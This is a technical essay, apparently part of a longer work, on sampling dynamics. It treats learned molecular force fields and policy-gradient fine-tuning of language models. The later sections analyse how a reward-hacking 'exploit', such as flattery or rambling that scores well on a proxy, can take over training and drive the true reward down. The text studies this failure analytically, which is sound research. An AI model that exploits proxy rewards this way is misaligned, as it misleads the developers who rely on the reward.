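A simulation can leave the Boltzmann distribution unchanged without ever reaching it, as a program that never moved an atom would. The simulation must also be ergodic, which means that averages over a long enough run equal averages over the equilibrium distribution. Raja, Amin and colleagues (2024), in *Stability-Aware Training of Machine Learning Force Fields with Differentiable Boltzmann Estimators*, note that chemists rely on ergodicity whenever they compute a property by averaging over a simulation. The random kicks make ergodicity plausible because they give a molecule some chance of getting from any shape to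 any other, as long as every barrier between them is finite. But ergodicity guarantees that the averages match only in the limit of unlimited time, and real runs are short.

### How long a barrier takes to cross

Suppose that a molecule has two stable shapes, and that every path between them climbs at least ΔE above the first. At equilibrium a state at the top of the barrier has a weight of exp(−ΔE/kT) relative to one at the bottom, and roughly that fraction of attempts to cross will succeed. With ν attempts per unit of time, the average wait is about

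t ≈ (1/ν) exp(ΔE/kT)

The table assumes one attempt per picosecond (a trillionth of a second) and simulation steps of one femtosecond, a thousand times shorter.

| Barrier | Average wait | Simulation steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kT | 0.15 nanoseconds | 1.5 × 10⁵ |
| 10 kT | 22 nanoseconds | 2.2 × 10⁷ |
| 15 kT | 3.3 microseconds | 3.3 × 10⁹ |
| 20 kT | 0.5 milliseconds | 5 × 10¹¹ |

A barrier of 20 kT is about 12 kilocalories per mole at room temperature, which is an ordinary height. In 2024, Wang and colleagues put the speed of learned potentials at around a nanosecond of simulated time per day, and that of classical formulas at more than a microsecond. At those speeds, one crossing would take well over a thousand years with a learned potential and up to about 16 months with a classical one.

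A metastable shape is one that a molecule leaves only after a very long time. Within it, the molecule quickly explores all the small variations, the averages stop drifting, and the run looks finished. Suppose a molecule has two such shapes with equal weight, separated by a 20 kT barrier. It should spend half its time in each, but a one-microsecond run has only about a 0.2% chance of crossing the barrier, so it will almost certainly show the molecule spending 100% of its time in the starting shape. In practice, the results are therefore independent of the starting shape only when the run is much longer than the slowest crossing time. Starting several runs from different shapes is a good check, though it can't reveal a shape that nobody thought to start from.

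Enhanced sampling helps the molecule leave a basin sooner. Metadynamics, for example, adds a small hill of artificial energy wherever the run has already been along a few chosen coordinates, such as the length of a bond. The hills gradually fill the basin until the molecule escapes. If the added energy has settled at B(x), the run samples exp(−[U(x) + B(x)]/kT), and weighting each configuration by exp(B(x)/kT) recovers the original proportions. However, the user has to choose coordinates that include the slow motion.

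### What equilibrium does to an error in the potential

A long run on a learned potential converges to the Boltzmann distribution of that potential, including its errors. At 300 K, each kilocalorie per mole of error changes a configuration's relative weight by a factor of 5.4. *Accuracy and Efficiency Benchmarks of Pretrained Machine Learning Potentials for Molecular Simulations* (Eastman, Pretti and Markland, 2026) tested 15 general-purpose potentials on energy differences between shapes of the same molecule, for 800 molecules and pairs of molecules. The potentials' mean errors ranged from 0.53 to 3.73 kilocalories per mole, enough to change relative weights at 300 K by factors of 2.4 to more than 500.

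Errors can be far larger where the potential has no training data. A configuration whose true energy is 50 kilocalories per mole above normal should have a relative weight of about 10⁻³⁶. If the learned potential gives it an ordinary energy, it becomes as likely as an ordinary configuration. Yuan and Head-Gordon (2025), in *Teachers that teach the irrelevant*, call such regions "holes" and note that most possible configurations are chemically irrelevant, so training sets hardly cover them. The number of irrelevant configurations matters as well as their energy. If a potential lets a hydrogen atom drift away from a molecule without raising the energy, the loose atom can be anywhere in the simulation box, while an attached one is confined to a tiny volume. The exact equilibrium of such a potential could consist almost entirely of broken molecules. In that case, a simulation would give sensible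 results only if it had not reached equilibrium.

Enhanced sampling can expose errors in a learned potential. Yuan and Head-Gordon ran metadynamics on the reaction in which HO₂ splits into a hydrogen atom and O₂, using a potential trained only on chemically relevant configurations. The potential gave too low an energy for breaking the O₂ bond, so the simulation sampled unphysical fragments, which made the products look far too favourable. Guan and co-workers had earlier added 46,182 quantum-chemical calculations to the same training set over 50 rounds, but simulations were still occasionally unstable.

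### How runs fall into holes

Yuan and Head-Gordon's simulations of a single aspirin molecule at 500 K could fail within tens of picoseconds. Either the angle between two hydrogens on the same carbon shrank until the hydrogens collided and flew apart, or a carbon–hydrogen bond stretched and the hydrogen floated off with no force resisting it. In liquid water, the potential had a hole at bond angles above 150°, far from the true angle of about 105°. A molecule that fell into the hole straightened, took up more room and hit a neighbour, and the whole simulation failed within tens of picoseconds.

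Raja and colleagues, who describe such failures as irreversible, measured how long runs last before one occurs. They trained a network called SchNet on 1,000 aspirin structures and started 256 one-nanosecond runs at 500 K, counting a run as unstable once a bond length strayed too far from normal. The median run lasted 42 picoseconds. At 350 K, about 80% of runs had failed by the end of the nanosecond. If failures come at a steady rate over a single barrier, these two results imply, as a rough estimate, that the barrier around a hole can be as low as about 5 kilocalories per mole. Breaking a real carbon–hydrogen bond takes around 100.

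Their remedy, stability-aware training, looks for holes by running into them. The program runs 128 simulations in parallel until a set fraction fail, then rewinds the failed ones to just before the failure. From there it runs short simulations and adjusts the potential until a measurable property, such as the distribution of distances between atoms, matches its reference value. The adjustment needs to know how the average of a property f responds to a parameter θ of the potential, and at equilibrium the answer is a covariance:

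d⟨f⟩/dθ = −Cov(f, ∂U/∂θ) / kT

This is the turning-point formula from the three-output model, with the change in energy replacing the proxy reward. Raja and colleagues note that it is related to policy gradients. The formula assumes samples from equilibrium, but short runs started next to a failure can give only approximate equilibrium samples.

The method still worked well. Median stable time for aspirin rose from 42 to 602 picoseconds, longer than for potentials trained conventionally on 10,000 or 50,000 structures, and at 350 K almost no run failed. For a box of 64 water molecules at 300 K, simulated with a different network, the method increased the number of runs that lasted the full nanosecond from one in five to all five. The estimated diffusion rate rose from 1.3 to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s, close to the reference value of 2.3 × 10⁻⁹. Although the potential became more stable, its errors on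 held-out energies and forces, the usual test of a potential, rose slightly.

Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals*, found a sharper mismatch. They trained five kinds of network on the same 1,000 configurations of a 149-atom cadmium selenide cluster, measured force errors on 2,000 others, and ran a one-nanosecond simulation with each network at 300 K. When a simulation failed, they added configurations on which an ensemble of networks disagreed, then retrained the network and ran the simulation again.

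| Network | Force error (meV/Å) | Configurations added | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro | 12 | 95 | Unstable |
| MACE | 24 | 34 | Stable for 1 ns |
| NequIP | 28 | 0 | Stable for 1 ns |
| PaiNN | 34 | 100 | Unstable |
| SchNet | 89 | Repeated rounds | Failed by 40 ps |

The network with the smallest error never became stable, while one with more than twice the error was stable without help. Each test used one starting structure and one temperature, so the order might change if the tests were repeated. Accuracy still has some bearing on stability, since the least accurate network failed fastest.

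The source of the test configurations explains the mismatch. Usman and colleagues drew both training and test sets from a short quantum-mechanical simulation, which, like real molecules, almost never visits holes. The test error is therefore an average over configurations reached under the true potential, but stability depends on the configurations reached under the learned one. A sample from a reference policy can miss a rare exploit for the same reason.

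More data does help. In *UniFFBench*, Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) simulated about 1,500 minerals for 50 picoseconds each. Two older general-purpose potentials, CHGNet and M3GNet, failed on more than 85% of them, counting runs that finished but got a property wrong by more than 100%. ORB, MatterSim and two potentials trained on much larger datasets completed every run. Eastman and colleagues simulated a drug-like molecule in water for 100 picoseconds at 400 K with each of their 15 potentials, and no bond broke. These results are encouraging, but the runs are short. A potential that failed once per nanosecond on average would pass a 100-picosecond test about nine times out of ten.

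*MOFSimBench* (2025), which tests interatomic potentials on porous crystals, reports that a system in an unphysical configuration can often relax back to a sensible one. Whether it does depends on the shape of the hole in the potential energy surface and on how much configuration space lies beyond it.

### Forces without an energy

Everything so far assumes that the forces are the slope of some energy, even if that energy is wrong. Some networks predict forces directly, which is faster because it skips a differentiation, but the predicted forces may not be the slope of any energy. Forces like this are called non-conservative, and an atom that they push around a closed loop can return with more energy than it started with.

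Detailed balance is impossible when the force is non-conservative, because the probability flows from drift and diffusion cancel everywhere only if the force equals kT∇log p, which is a gradient. The system may still settle into a steady state, but one in which probability currents keep circulating. *Steady-State Equilibrium and Nonequilibrium Noisy Network Dynamics* (2026) works out such states for random motion near a stable point and recovers ordinary equilibrium when the non-conservative part of the force vanishes.

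A particle on a spring in two dimensions shows what changes. Let the force have a sideways part, at right angles to the spring's pull and a fraction ε as strong. Solving the Langevin equation for the steady state gives an effective temperature of

T / [1 − (εω/γ)²]

where ω is the natural frequency of the spring. With T = 300 K, a sideways force of 1% and a friction rate of 0.02ω, the particle behaves as if it were at 400 K. Ten times more friction brings it down to 301 K. With a friction rate below 0.01ω there is no steady state at all, and the particle spirals outwards. The Boltzmann distribution doesn't contain γ, so at equilibrium the choice of friction affects only how fast the system gets there. Here it affects where the system ends up.

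Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, observed all of this in simulated water. With no thermostat, a direct-force network trained specifically on water heated it by about 7 K per picosecond, and the general-purpose ORB heated it ten times faster. Langevin friction controlled the heating only if it was strong. Under ORB, the water was 51 K too hot with a thermostat time constant of 1,000 femtoseconds, 4 K too hot at 100 and 0.4 K too hot at 10. But with the network trained on water, friction that strong slowed diffusion about fivefold. A run then needed far longer to collect independent samples, which cancelled the gain in speed. A gentler thermostat that controls only the total kinetic energy kept the average temperature under ORB within about 1 K of the target, even though the hydrogen atoms were 36 K too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 K too cold.

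More accurate networks have smaller violations, and *How simple can you go?* (2025) argues that a network can learn to conserve energy approximately without a built-in constraint. Bigi and colleagues recommend using direct forces for most steps and correcting them with conservative forces every eighth step. In their tests, the results were practically indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative run.

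### Which errors a run can reach

A hole in a potential affects a simulation only once the simulation reaches it. Tai, Ogbebor and Freitas (2026), in *Stable Machine Learning Potentials for Liquid Metals via Dataset Engineering*, measured how long that takes in liquid copper. Their first potential, trained on snapshots from quantum-mechanical simulations, was stable for the solid and for the liquid near its melting point of 1,358 K. At 2,500 K every run eventually crashed, and the time to failure was roughly inversely proportional to the number of atoms. They explain this by assuming that each collision between atoms has the same small chance of producing a configuration the potential can't handle. If so, a potential that lasts a nanosecond with 500 atoms will last about 10 picoseconds with 50,000, and the liquid properties they want to study require tens of thousands of atoms.

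The missing configurations had atoms very close together. Tai and colleagues supplied them by randomly displacing atoms in a perfect crystal. The potential failed above roughly 800 K with small displacements and above roughly 2,000 K with somewhat larger ones. With still larger displacements, it was stable at every temperature they tried. We would expect such sharp thresholds from the barrier formula, because a barrier of 10 kT at 1,000 K is only 5 kT at 2,000 K, where runs cross it about 150 times as often.

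External work, as well as heat, can push a system over an energy barrier. In *Emergent Fatigue Dynamics from Foundational Interatomic Potentials*, Tan, Jasperson and colleagues (2026) compared a learned potential with an older physics-based one that agreed with it on many properties near equilibrium. When they repeatedly stressed a material with a tiny flaw, the learned potential predicted far more permanent deformation. The two potentials differed most at energies well above those that heat alone would reach. Neither potential is exact, but the comparison shows that external work can reveal disagreements that an undisturbed simulation would never show.

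A finite simulation therefore encounters only some of the errors in its substitute energy function, just as a finite training run encounters only some of the errors in its substitute reward. In a simulation, barriers keep some errors out of reach. A hole behind a 20 kT barrier has almost no effect on a one-nanosecond run, however much weight it has at equilibrium. A policy faces no such barrier between texts, but exploits can be out of reach because they are rare in its samples. Cooling a molecule makes holes harder to reach, whereas lowering β, which acts as the temperature in fine-tuning, makes exploits easier to reach because it weakens the pull towards a reference policy under which they are rare.

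## What path does a policy-gradient update take?

The errors a fine-tuning run reaches depend partly on the update rule, because two rules can increase the same objective while passing through quite different policies. One rule produces policies that match the equilibrium predictions exactly at every step.

### An unfinished run as a hotter equilibrium

Give each output a its own adjustable number θ_a, called a logit, and let the policy be

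π_a = exp(θ_a) / Σ exp(θ_b)

Now change the logits by small amounts d_a. The mean reward changes by Cov(d, r), the covariance under the current policy, and the new policy lies about ½Var(d) nats from the old one. The natural gradient is the change that raises the mean reward most for a given divergence from the current policy. With Var(d) fixed, the covariance is largest when d is proportional to r. (Adding a constant to every logit leaves the policy unchanged.) So each logit rises at a rate equal to its own reward, and a run that starts at the reference policy satisfies

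π_t(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(t r_a)

This is the tilted distribution with λ = t. Time here is continuous, and an update with step size η advances it by η.

With a penalty, the modified score r_a − β log(π_a/π_ref(a)) replaces the reward. Write ℓ_a for the amount by which training has moved logit a. Up to a constant shared by all outputs, ℓ_a is also the log ratio in the penalty, so

dℓ_a/dt = r_a − βℓ_a

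The solution that starts from zero is ℓ_a = λ(t) r_a, with

λ(t) = (1 − exp(−βt)) / β

The policy therefore stays in the tilted family throughout training. λ starts at 0 and approaches 1/β, where the distribution maximises the objective. Stopping early gives the exact equilibrium for a larger penalty, β/(1 − exp(−βt)), which corresponds to a higher temperature in physical terms. In the three-output model at β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 0.49 at t = 4.2, falls below zero at t = 12.6 and approaches −0.19.

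Tan and Hong derive this path for many prompts at once. Under the natural gradient, a prompt's frequency in the training data cancels out of its update, so common and rare prompts move along their own tilted families at the same pace. For right-or-wrong rewards, they also show that the divergence from the final equilibrium to the current policy depends only on the two accuracies. It equals the divergence between two biased coins with those probabilities of heads. If the final accuracy on a prompt is 99% and the current accuracy is 90%, the divergence is 0.07 nats.

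This derivation depends on measuring step size by the change in the policy, whereas ordinary gradient ascent measures it by the change in the parameters.

### Why rare outputs move slowly

The plain policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to its own effect on the mean reward. A nudge to logit a alone changes the mean reward by the covariance between r and an indicator for output a, so

dθ_a/dt = π_a (r_a − E[r])

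The policy gradient multiplies each output's natural-gradient update by π_a, the output's probability. An output with a high reward but a probability of one in a thousand therefore moves a thousand times more slowly than it would under the natural gradient.

Suppose two outputs have rewards 1 and 0, and the better one has probability p, which starts small. Its logit rises at a rate of p(1 − p) and the other's falls at the same rate, so the log-odds grow at 2p(1 − p). While p is small, 1/p falls by about 2 per unit of time, so the better output takes about 1/(2p) units of time to reach 50%, where p is its starting probability. Under the natural gradient, the log-odds grow at a constant rate of 1, and it takes about ln(1/p). The table gives the exact times.

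| Starting probability p | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 506 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 500,000 |

A barrier of height −ln p, measured in units of kT, delays a molecule by the same factor of 1/p.

The end of the run is also slow, because the worse output's logit stops moving as that output becomes rare. By symmetry, the better output takes as long to go from 50% to 99% as it took to go from 1% to 50%.

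The extra factor also changes the turning-point condition. Under the natural gradient without a penalty, the mean gold reward changes at the rate Cov(g, r). Under the plain gradient it changes at the rate

dE[g]/dt = Σ π_a² (g_a − E[g]) (r_a − E[r])

where each output counts by the square of its probability. At the start of the three-output model, the exploit reduces the natural-gradient rate by about 2%, but it reduces the plain-gradient rate by only about 0.01%. The gold reward can therefore keep rising well past the point where the ordinary covariance would have turned negative.

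### The three outputs under training

The next table shows how the three-output model changes under the plain gradient with no penalty. The figures come from integrating the equation above, with an approximation for the late stages.

| Time | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy | Mean gold | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
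| 100 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0.0003 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.9994 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.3 |
| 13,000 | 0.0001 | 0.9994 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.3 |
| 15,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.9994 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 6.9 |

The probability of the good output passes 90% after about 13 time units. The gold reward climbs to 0.9997, about twice the highest value that any tilted distribution reaches, and stays there for thousands of time units. The exploit replaces the good output at around 14,000 time units. Its probability rises from 1% to 90% in only about 60 time units, and the gold reward drops from 0.98 to −0.80.

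The exploit takes much longer to take over than the 500 units expected from a probability of 0.001, because training first makes it rarer. While the good output's probability rises, its logit gains about as much as the ordinary output's logit loses, and the exploit's logit hardly moves. The exploit's probability is then roughly proportional to the square root of the product of the other two probabilities, which shrinks as the ordinary output disappears. It falls to a minimum of about 0.00008, less than a tenth of its starting value. For a rare exploit, the takeover time is about π_ref(ordinary) π_ref(good) / [6 π_ref(exploit)²], so an exploit ten times rarer takes about a hundred times as long. Under the natural gradient, making the exploit ten times rarer would add only 2.3 units.

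This path leaves the tilted family. At t = 100 the policy lies 2.3 nats from the reference policy, and its mean proxy and gold rewards are both 0.99. The tilted distribution at the same divergence necessarily has a higher mean proxy reward, 1.12, but its mean gold reward is only 0.36. The prediction that gold reward depends only on the divergence fails here, although the two cases share a reference policy and a proxy and differ only in the update rule.

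Slow learning is not necessarily safe. If we swap the gold rewards but keep the proxy rewards, so that the output that starts at 9.9% is the exploit and the one that starts at 0.1% is the good answer, every gold value in the table changes sign. Under the natural gradient, the gold reward falls to −0.49, recovers to zero at t = 4.6 and approaches 1. Under the plain gradient, it falls to −0.99 by t = 100 and stays near −1 until about t = 14,000. The proxy now ranks the best answer first, but this does not help while training almost never produces that answer. In both versions, the plain gradient favours outputs that are already common and have fairly high proxy rewards.

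A penalty limits how far the policy eventually moves, but it can also bring the policy to a distant exploit sooner. A rough calculation with β = 0.2 suggests that the original model needs only about 600 time units for the exploit to take over. The penalty keeps the ordinary output at about 6% instead of letting it vanish, which stops the good output's logit from pulling further ahead. The exploit then stays about ten times as common as it becomes without a penalty.

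### How bad can the wait be?

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three outputs, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, using exact gradients and a step size of 0.4. When the outputs' initial probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to the best one after 100 iterations. When the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy moves to the second-best output and takes more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

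This happens because, at the first update from the bad start, the second-best output's logit rises more than four times as fast as the best output's. The mean reward is 0.15, so the rates are 0.05 × 0.75 for the second-best output and 0.01 × 0.85 for the best. As the second-best output becomes common, the mean reward approaches 0.9 and the best output's advantage shrinks to 0.1. The natural gradient would have put the best output ahead in about 40 steps of the same size.

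For three outputs, Mei and colleagues also work out when the best one stops losing ground. Its probability can keep reaching new lows until its ratio to the probability of the worst output is at least

(r₂ − r₃) / [2(r₁ − r₂)]

where the rewards run from best to worst. In their example the best output must become four times as common as the worst. In the three-output model the threshold is one half, and the exploit's probability does bottom out when it is half the ordinary output's. The threshold is higher when the two best rewards are close together, so a proxy that barely separates an exploit from a good answer postpones the exploit for longer.

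Mei and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always reaches the best output eventually. After t steps, the mean reward falls short of the maximum by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best output has during the run. They also prove that the shortfall can't shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t. The bound is weak when c is small. In the three-output model, c is 0.00008, which makes 1/c² about 150 million.

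An entropy bonus, equivalent to a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, makes the convergence exponential. This agrees with the shorter wait under a penalty in the three-output model. But the guaranteed rate is proportional to the probability of the least likely output, which is so tiny for whole texts that the theorem gives no useful bound for a training run of any practical length.

The delays can be far worse when the reward depends on a sequence of decisions. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a chain of situations, called states, with at most three actions in each. The policy starts uniform, training starts from every state equally often, and the gradients are exact, so neither a poor start nor noise is to blame. Even so, the number of steps needed to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 is at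 least of order

|S|^(2^(c/(1 − γ))) / η

where |S| is the number of states, c is a constant, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the reward still matters. The source of this enormous number is a rule that links states along the chain. Apart from constants, each main state takes at least as long as the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If one state took 1,000 steps, ten applications of the rule would give about 10¹⁷³.

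The theorem doesn't show that fine-tuning faces such delays, even though writing a text is also a sequence of decisions with a reward at the end. Li and colleagues designed the chain to be difficult, and their policy has separate logits in every state. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee that the plain gradient will reach the optimum in reasonable time. The natural gradient has such a guarantee. The known upper bound on the number of steps it needs to get within ε of the optimal value grows only in proportion to 1/[(1 − γ)²ε] and doesn't depend on the number of states.

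### When every sampled answer scores about the same

In a language model the first visible sign of these delays is a group of answers with nearly equal rewards. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for a single prompt

‖gradient of E[r]‖ ≤ 6Lκ × SD(r)^(2/3)

Here SD(r) is the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy, L is the length of the output, and κ measures how strongly the parameters can move the next-token logits. If the model gives nearly all its probability to answers with the same score, the gradient is close to zero, even if that score is very low. The same holds for PPO at the start of each round, when the policy being updated is still the one that generated the samples.

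They looked for this problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many prompts whose rewards had a low mean and almost no variation. One was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, because the pretrained model often continued the text instead of answering. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the change in its mean reward was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under supervised training on correct answers. On IMDB, a film review dataset where few prompts had the problem, both correlations were 0.72.

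These correlations could have another cause, because prompts with little variation in reward are also prompts where good answers are hard to find by sampling. Razin and colleagues therefore ran three experiments on small classifiers, with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient without sampling. They trained the classifiers to spread their probability evenly over several labels, then rewarded one label with 1 and all the others with −1. For some inputs, the rewarded label was not among those the classifier had learned to give. On these inputs, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time even with exact gradients, while supervised training reached one quickly.

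They also prove that, for a simple linear model, reinforcement learning takes time of at least order 1/SD², while supervised training takes time of only order ln(1/SD). The two-output example shows the same scaling for reinforcement learning, since SD² is about p and the plain gradient's time of 1/(2p) is therefore about 1/(2 SD²). Supervised training avoids this delay because it raises the correct label's logit at a rate of 1 − π, which is largest when the label is rare.

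On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues tried the usual fixes of higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses, but none improved on the default training reward of 0.10. Supervised training before the policy-gradient stage raised the result to 0.54. Using only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual supervised steps gave 96% of the full benefit. In the two-output example, supervised training increases p, and the wait falls in proportion. The same mechanism could work against a developer if the supervised examples happened to contain an exploit.

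These experiments used modest models and no reward learned from human feedback. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses these limitations. It proves that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount, gold or proxy, is at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the proxy reward under the initial policy, averaged over prompts. This bound doesn't depend on how the reward model ranks answers, so training can be very slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, if it gives all the likely answers nearly the same score.

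To test this, they fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. A strong existing reward model supplied the gold reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing the differences between gold scores without changing the scores' order. They then normalised them all to a common scale.

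| Reward | Variance under the initial policy | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained proxies | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.11 | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.26 | 100% |

Across the six proxies, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in proxy reward after one epoch (one pass through the prompts) and 0.83 with the rise in gold reward. Training on the compressed gold reward raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies raised the gold score faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold score under a proxy levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

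The result is important for choosing a reward model, but it doesn't show that training follows the plain gradient. Under the natural gradient without a penalty, the mean proxy reward rises at exactly the rate Var(r), so a strong early correlation with variance would appear there too. The slow period can last for the whole run under the plain gradient, but it is short under the natural gradient because the probability of a rare, high-scoring output grows exponentially and the variance grows with it.

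### Is PPO closer to the plain or the natural gradient?

An exact natural gradient is infeasible to compute for a large model. As Razin and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper, it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. For the Pythia model in their experiments, that matrix would have about 8 × 10¹⁸ entries. Developers instead use PPO, GRPO and similar methods, and theorists disagree about how to classify them.

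Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, describe PPO as a heuristic that approximates the natural gradient, since clipping is meant to keep each new policy close to the old one. They prove their theorems for the natural gradient and run their experiments with PPO. Li and colleagues also trace PPO to the natural gradient and suggest that their lower bound helps explain PPO's practical success.

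PPO resembles the natural gradient more in the size of its steps than in their direction. The natural gradient limits how much the policy changes and also chooses a different direction from the plain gradient within that limit, while PPO's clipping only removes the incentive to push a token's probability past a certain ratio to its old value. At the start of each round, PPO's gradient is the plain gradient, and Razin and colleagues proved in 2023 that the difference between the two stays small while the new policy stays close to the old one.

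With many passes over each batch, PPO could behave more like the natural gradient. Suppose an exploit differs from a normal answer by a single token, and each round raises that token's probability to the clipping limit, 1.2 times its previous value. The probability would then grow by the same factor every round, however rare the token was, and go from 0.1% to 50% in about 34 rounds. But this requires the exploit to appear in every batch, and the passes to raise its token's probability all the way to the limit. When they do, the limit also prevents a single lucky batch from suddenly making the exploit common.

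GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which in the two-output example with very large groups shortens the wait from about 1/(2p) to about 1/√p. For p = 0.001 that is 32 time units, compared with 7 for the natural gradient and 506 for the plain one. In the three-output model, the exploit takes over after about 300 time units instead of 14,000. Dividing all the rewards for a prompt by the same number changes only the speed, so the policy passes through the same sequence of distributions as before, and the gold reward still rises to almost 1 before it collapses.

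### What finite batches change

The calculations so far use exact averages over all outputs, but a real update uses a batch of samples. An output with a probability of 0.001 has a 6% chance of appearing in a group of 64. The exploit in the three-output model has only a 0.5% chance when it is at its rarest. If every output in the group is the good one, all the advantages are zero and the reward has no effect on the policy in that update.

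If one exploit does appear among 63 good answers, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 8 standard deviations and each good answer a slightly negative one. So instead of the smooth growth in the equations, there is a long series of updates that don't reinforce the exploit, interrupted by a few that reinforce it strongly. The same exploit could therefore appear at very different times in two runs that differ only in their random seed, and in some runs it would never appear. With 1,000 updates on one prompt and 64 samples per update, an output whose probability stayed at one in a million would have a 94% chance of never appearing.

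The natural gradient's short waits also assume exact averages. Its exponential growth begins with an output the policy has hardly ever produced, so with a sample-based approximation, that growth could still take a long time to start.

### What shared parameters change

These examples assume a separate logit for every output, which is their least realistic assumption. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, and each whole text has a tiny probability. If each text's logit changed at a rate proportional to that text's probability, fine-tuning would have no noticeable effect. Fine-tuning works because an update that raises the probability of one text also raises the probability of similar texts.

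Let f_a be a list of features of output a, such as its length, its tone or the presence of a certain phrase, and let the logit be the sum of those features times adjustable weights. A plain-gradient step then changes the logit of output a at the rate

Σ (f_a · f_b) π_b (r_b − E[r])

where the sum runs over all outputs b. An output can rise quickly without ever appearing in a sample, if it shares features with common outputs that score above average.

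Suppose an exploit comes in 1,000 variants, such as 1,000 ways of flattering the reader, with a total probability of 0.001. Each variant has a reward of 1, and the remaining probability is split equally among 1,000 ordinary answers with a reward of 0. With one logit per output, the variants take about 500,000 time units to gain most of the probability. If a single weight raises the probability of all the variants together, they take about 1,000, because the time then depends on the total probability of flattery rather than the probability of each flattering text.

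In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) prove that, for policies with shared features under a KL penalty, an update resembling the natural gradient converges exponentially if the feature matrix has full column rank. The matrix has a column for every pair of prompt and output, so full column rank requires at least as many features as pairs. This is impossible in practice for text, although they regard the assumption as mild because a developer can choose other features. When the condition does hold, their update moves the outputs' logits exactly as the plain gradient does when each output has its own logit, so the result provides little information about the effect of sharing features.

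The three-output model with a single weight shows how much sharing matters. Suppose the proxy rewards length, and the ordinary answer, the good answer and the exploit, a very long ramble, have lengths of 0, 1 and 2, equal to their proxy rewards. If training can adjust only a weight w on length, the policy is π_ref(a) exp(w r_a), which is the tilted distribution with λ = w. The plain gradient raises w at the rate Var(r). The gold reward peaks at 0.49 after about 14 time units. The exploit becomes as likely as the good answer after about 19, compared with 14,000 when each output had its own logit.

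The reward, the reference policy and the update rule are the same in both cases. If each output has its own logit, the exploit can become common only through the rare times the policy samples it. Every good answer the policy writes makes the exploit more likely if the policy instead has a single weight on length. Shared parameters can also lower the probability of an exploit that resembles low-scoring answers, as those answers become less likely.

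## Does training settle at the tilted distribution?

A run can end away from the tilted distribution because its updates converge somewhere else, because it stops before they converge, or because the target changes during training. The plain-gradient examples showed that slow updates can leave a run unconverged when it stops. In those examples the penalty always pushed the updates in the direction the objective requires, but in much real software it pushes them in a different direction.

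### Estimating the penalty from samples

Training programs estimate the KL divergence from outputs that the current policy writes. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compare three common estimates, which practitioners call K1, K2 and K3. For a sampled output y,

K1 = log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

K2 = ½ (K1)²

K3 = K1 + π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1

K1 is the definition of the divergence without the averaging, so its mean equals the divergence, but single values vary a lot and can be negative. The ratio π_ref(y)/π(y) averages 1 over the policy's outputs, so K3 has the same mean as K1. K3 is usually less noisy than K1 and is never negative. K2's mean differs from the divergence, but only slightly when the two policies are close.

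A program also has to put the estimate somewhere. It can subtract βK from the reward, as PPO does in RLHF, or add βK to the loss, as GRPO does. The choice matters because the gradient of the average estimate has two parts:

∇E[K] = E[K ∇log π(y)] + E[∇K]

The first part comes from changes in how often the policy writes each output, and the second from changes in the estimate for a given output. Putting K in the reward gives only the first part, because the program treats K as a fixed number. Automatic differentiation works on outputs the policy has already written, so putting K in the loss gives only the second part.

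For K1 the second part vanishes. The reference policy doesn't depend on the parameters, so

E[∇K1] = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

K1 is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence whether it is used in the reward or in the loss. Using it in the reward gives exactly the gradient of the KL divergence, but in the loss it adds only noise, with no penalty on average.

For K3 the second part is

E[∇K3] = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y)

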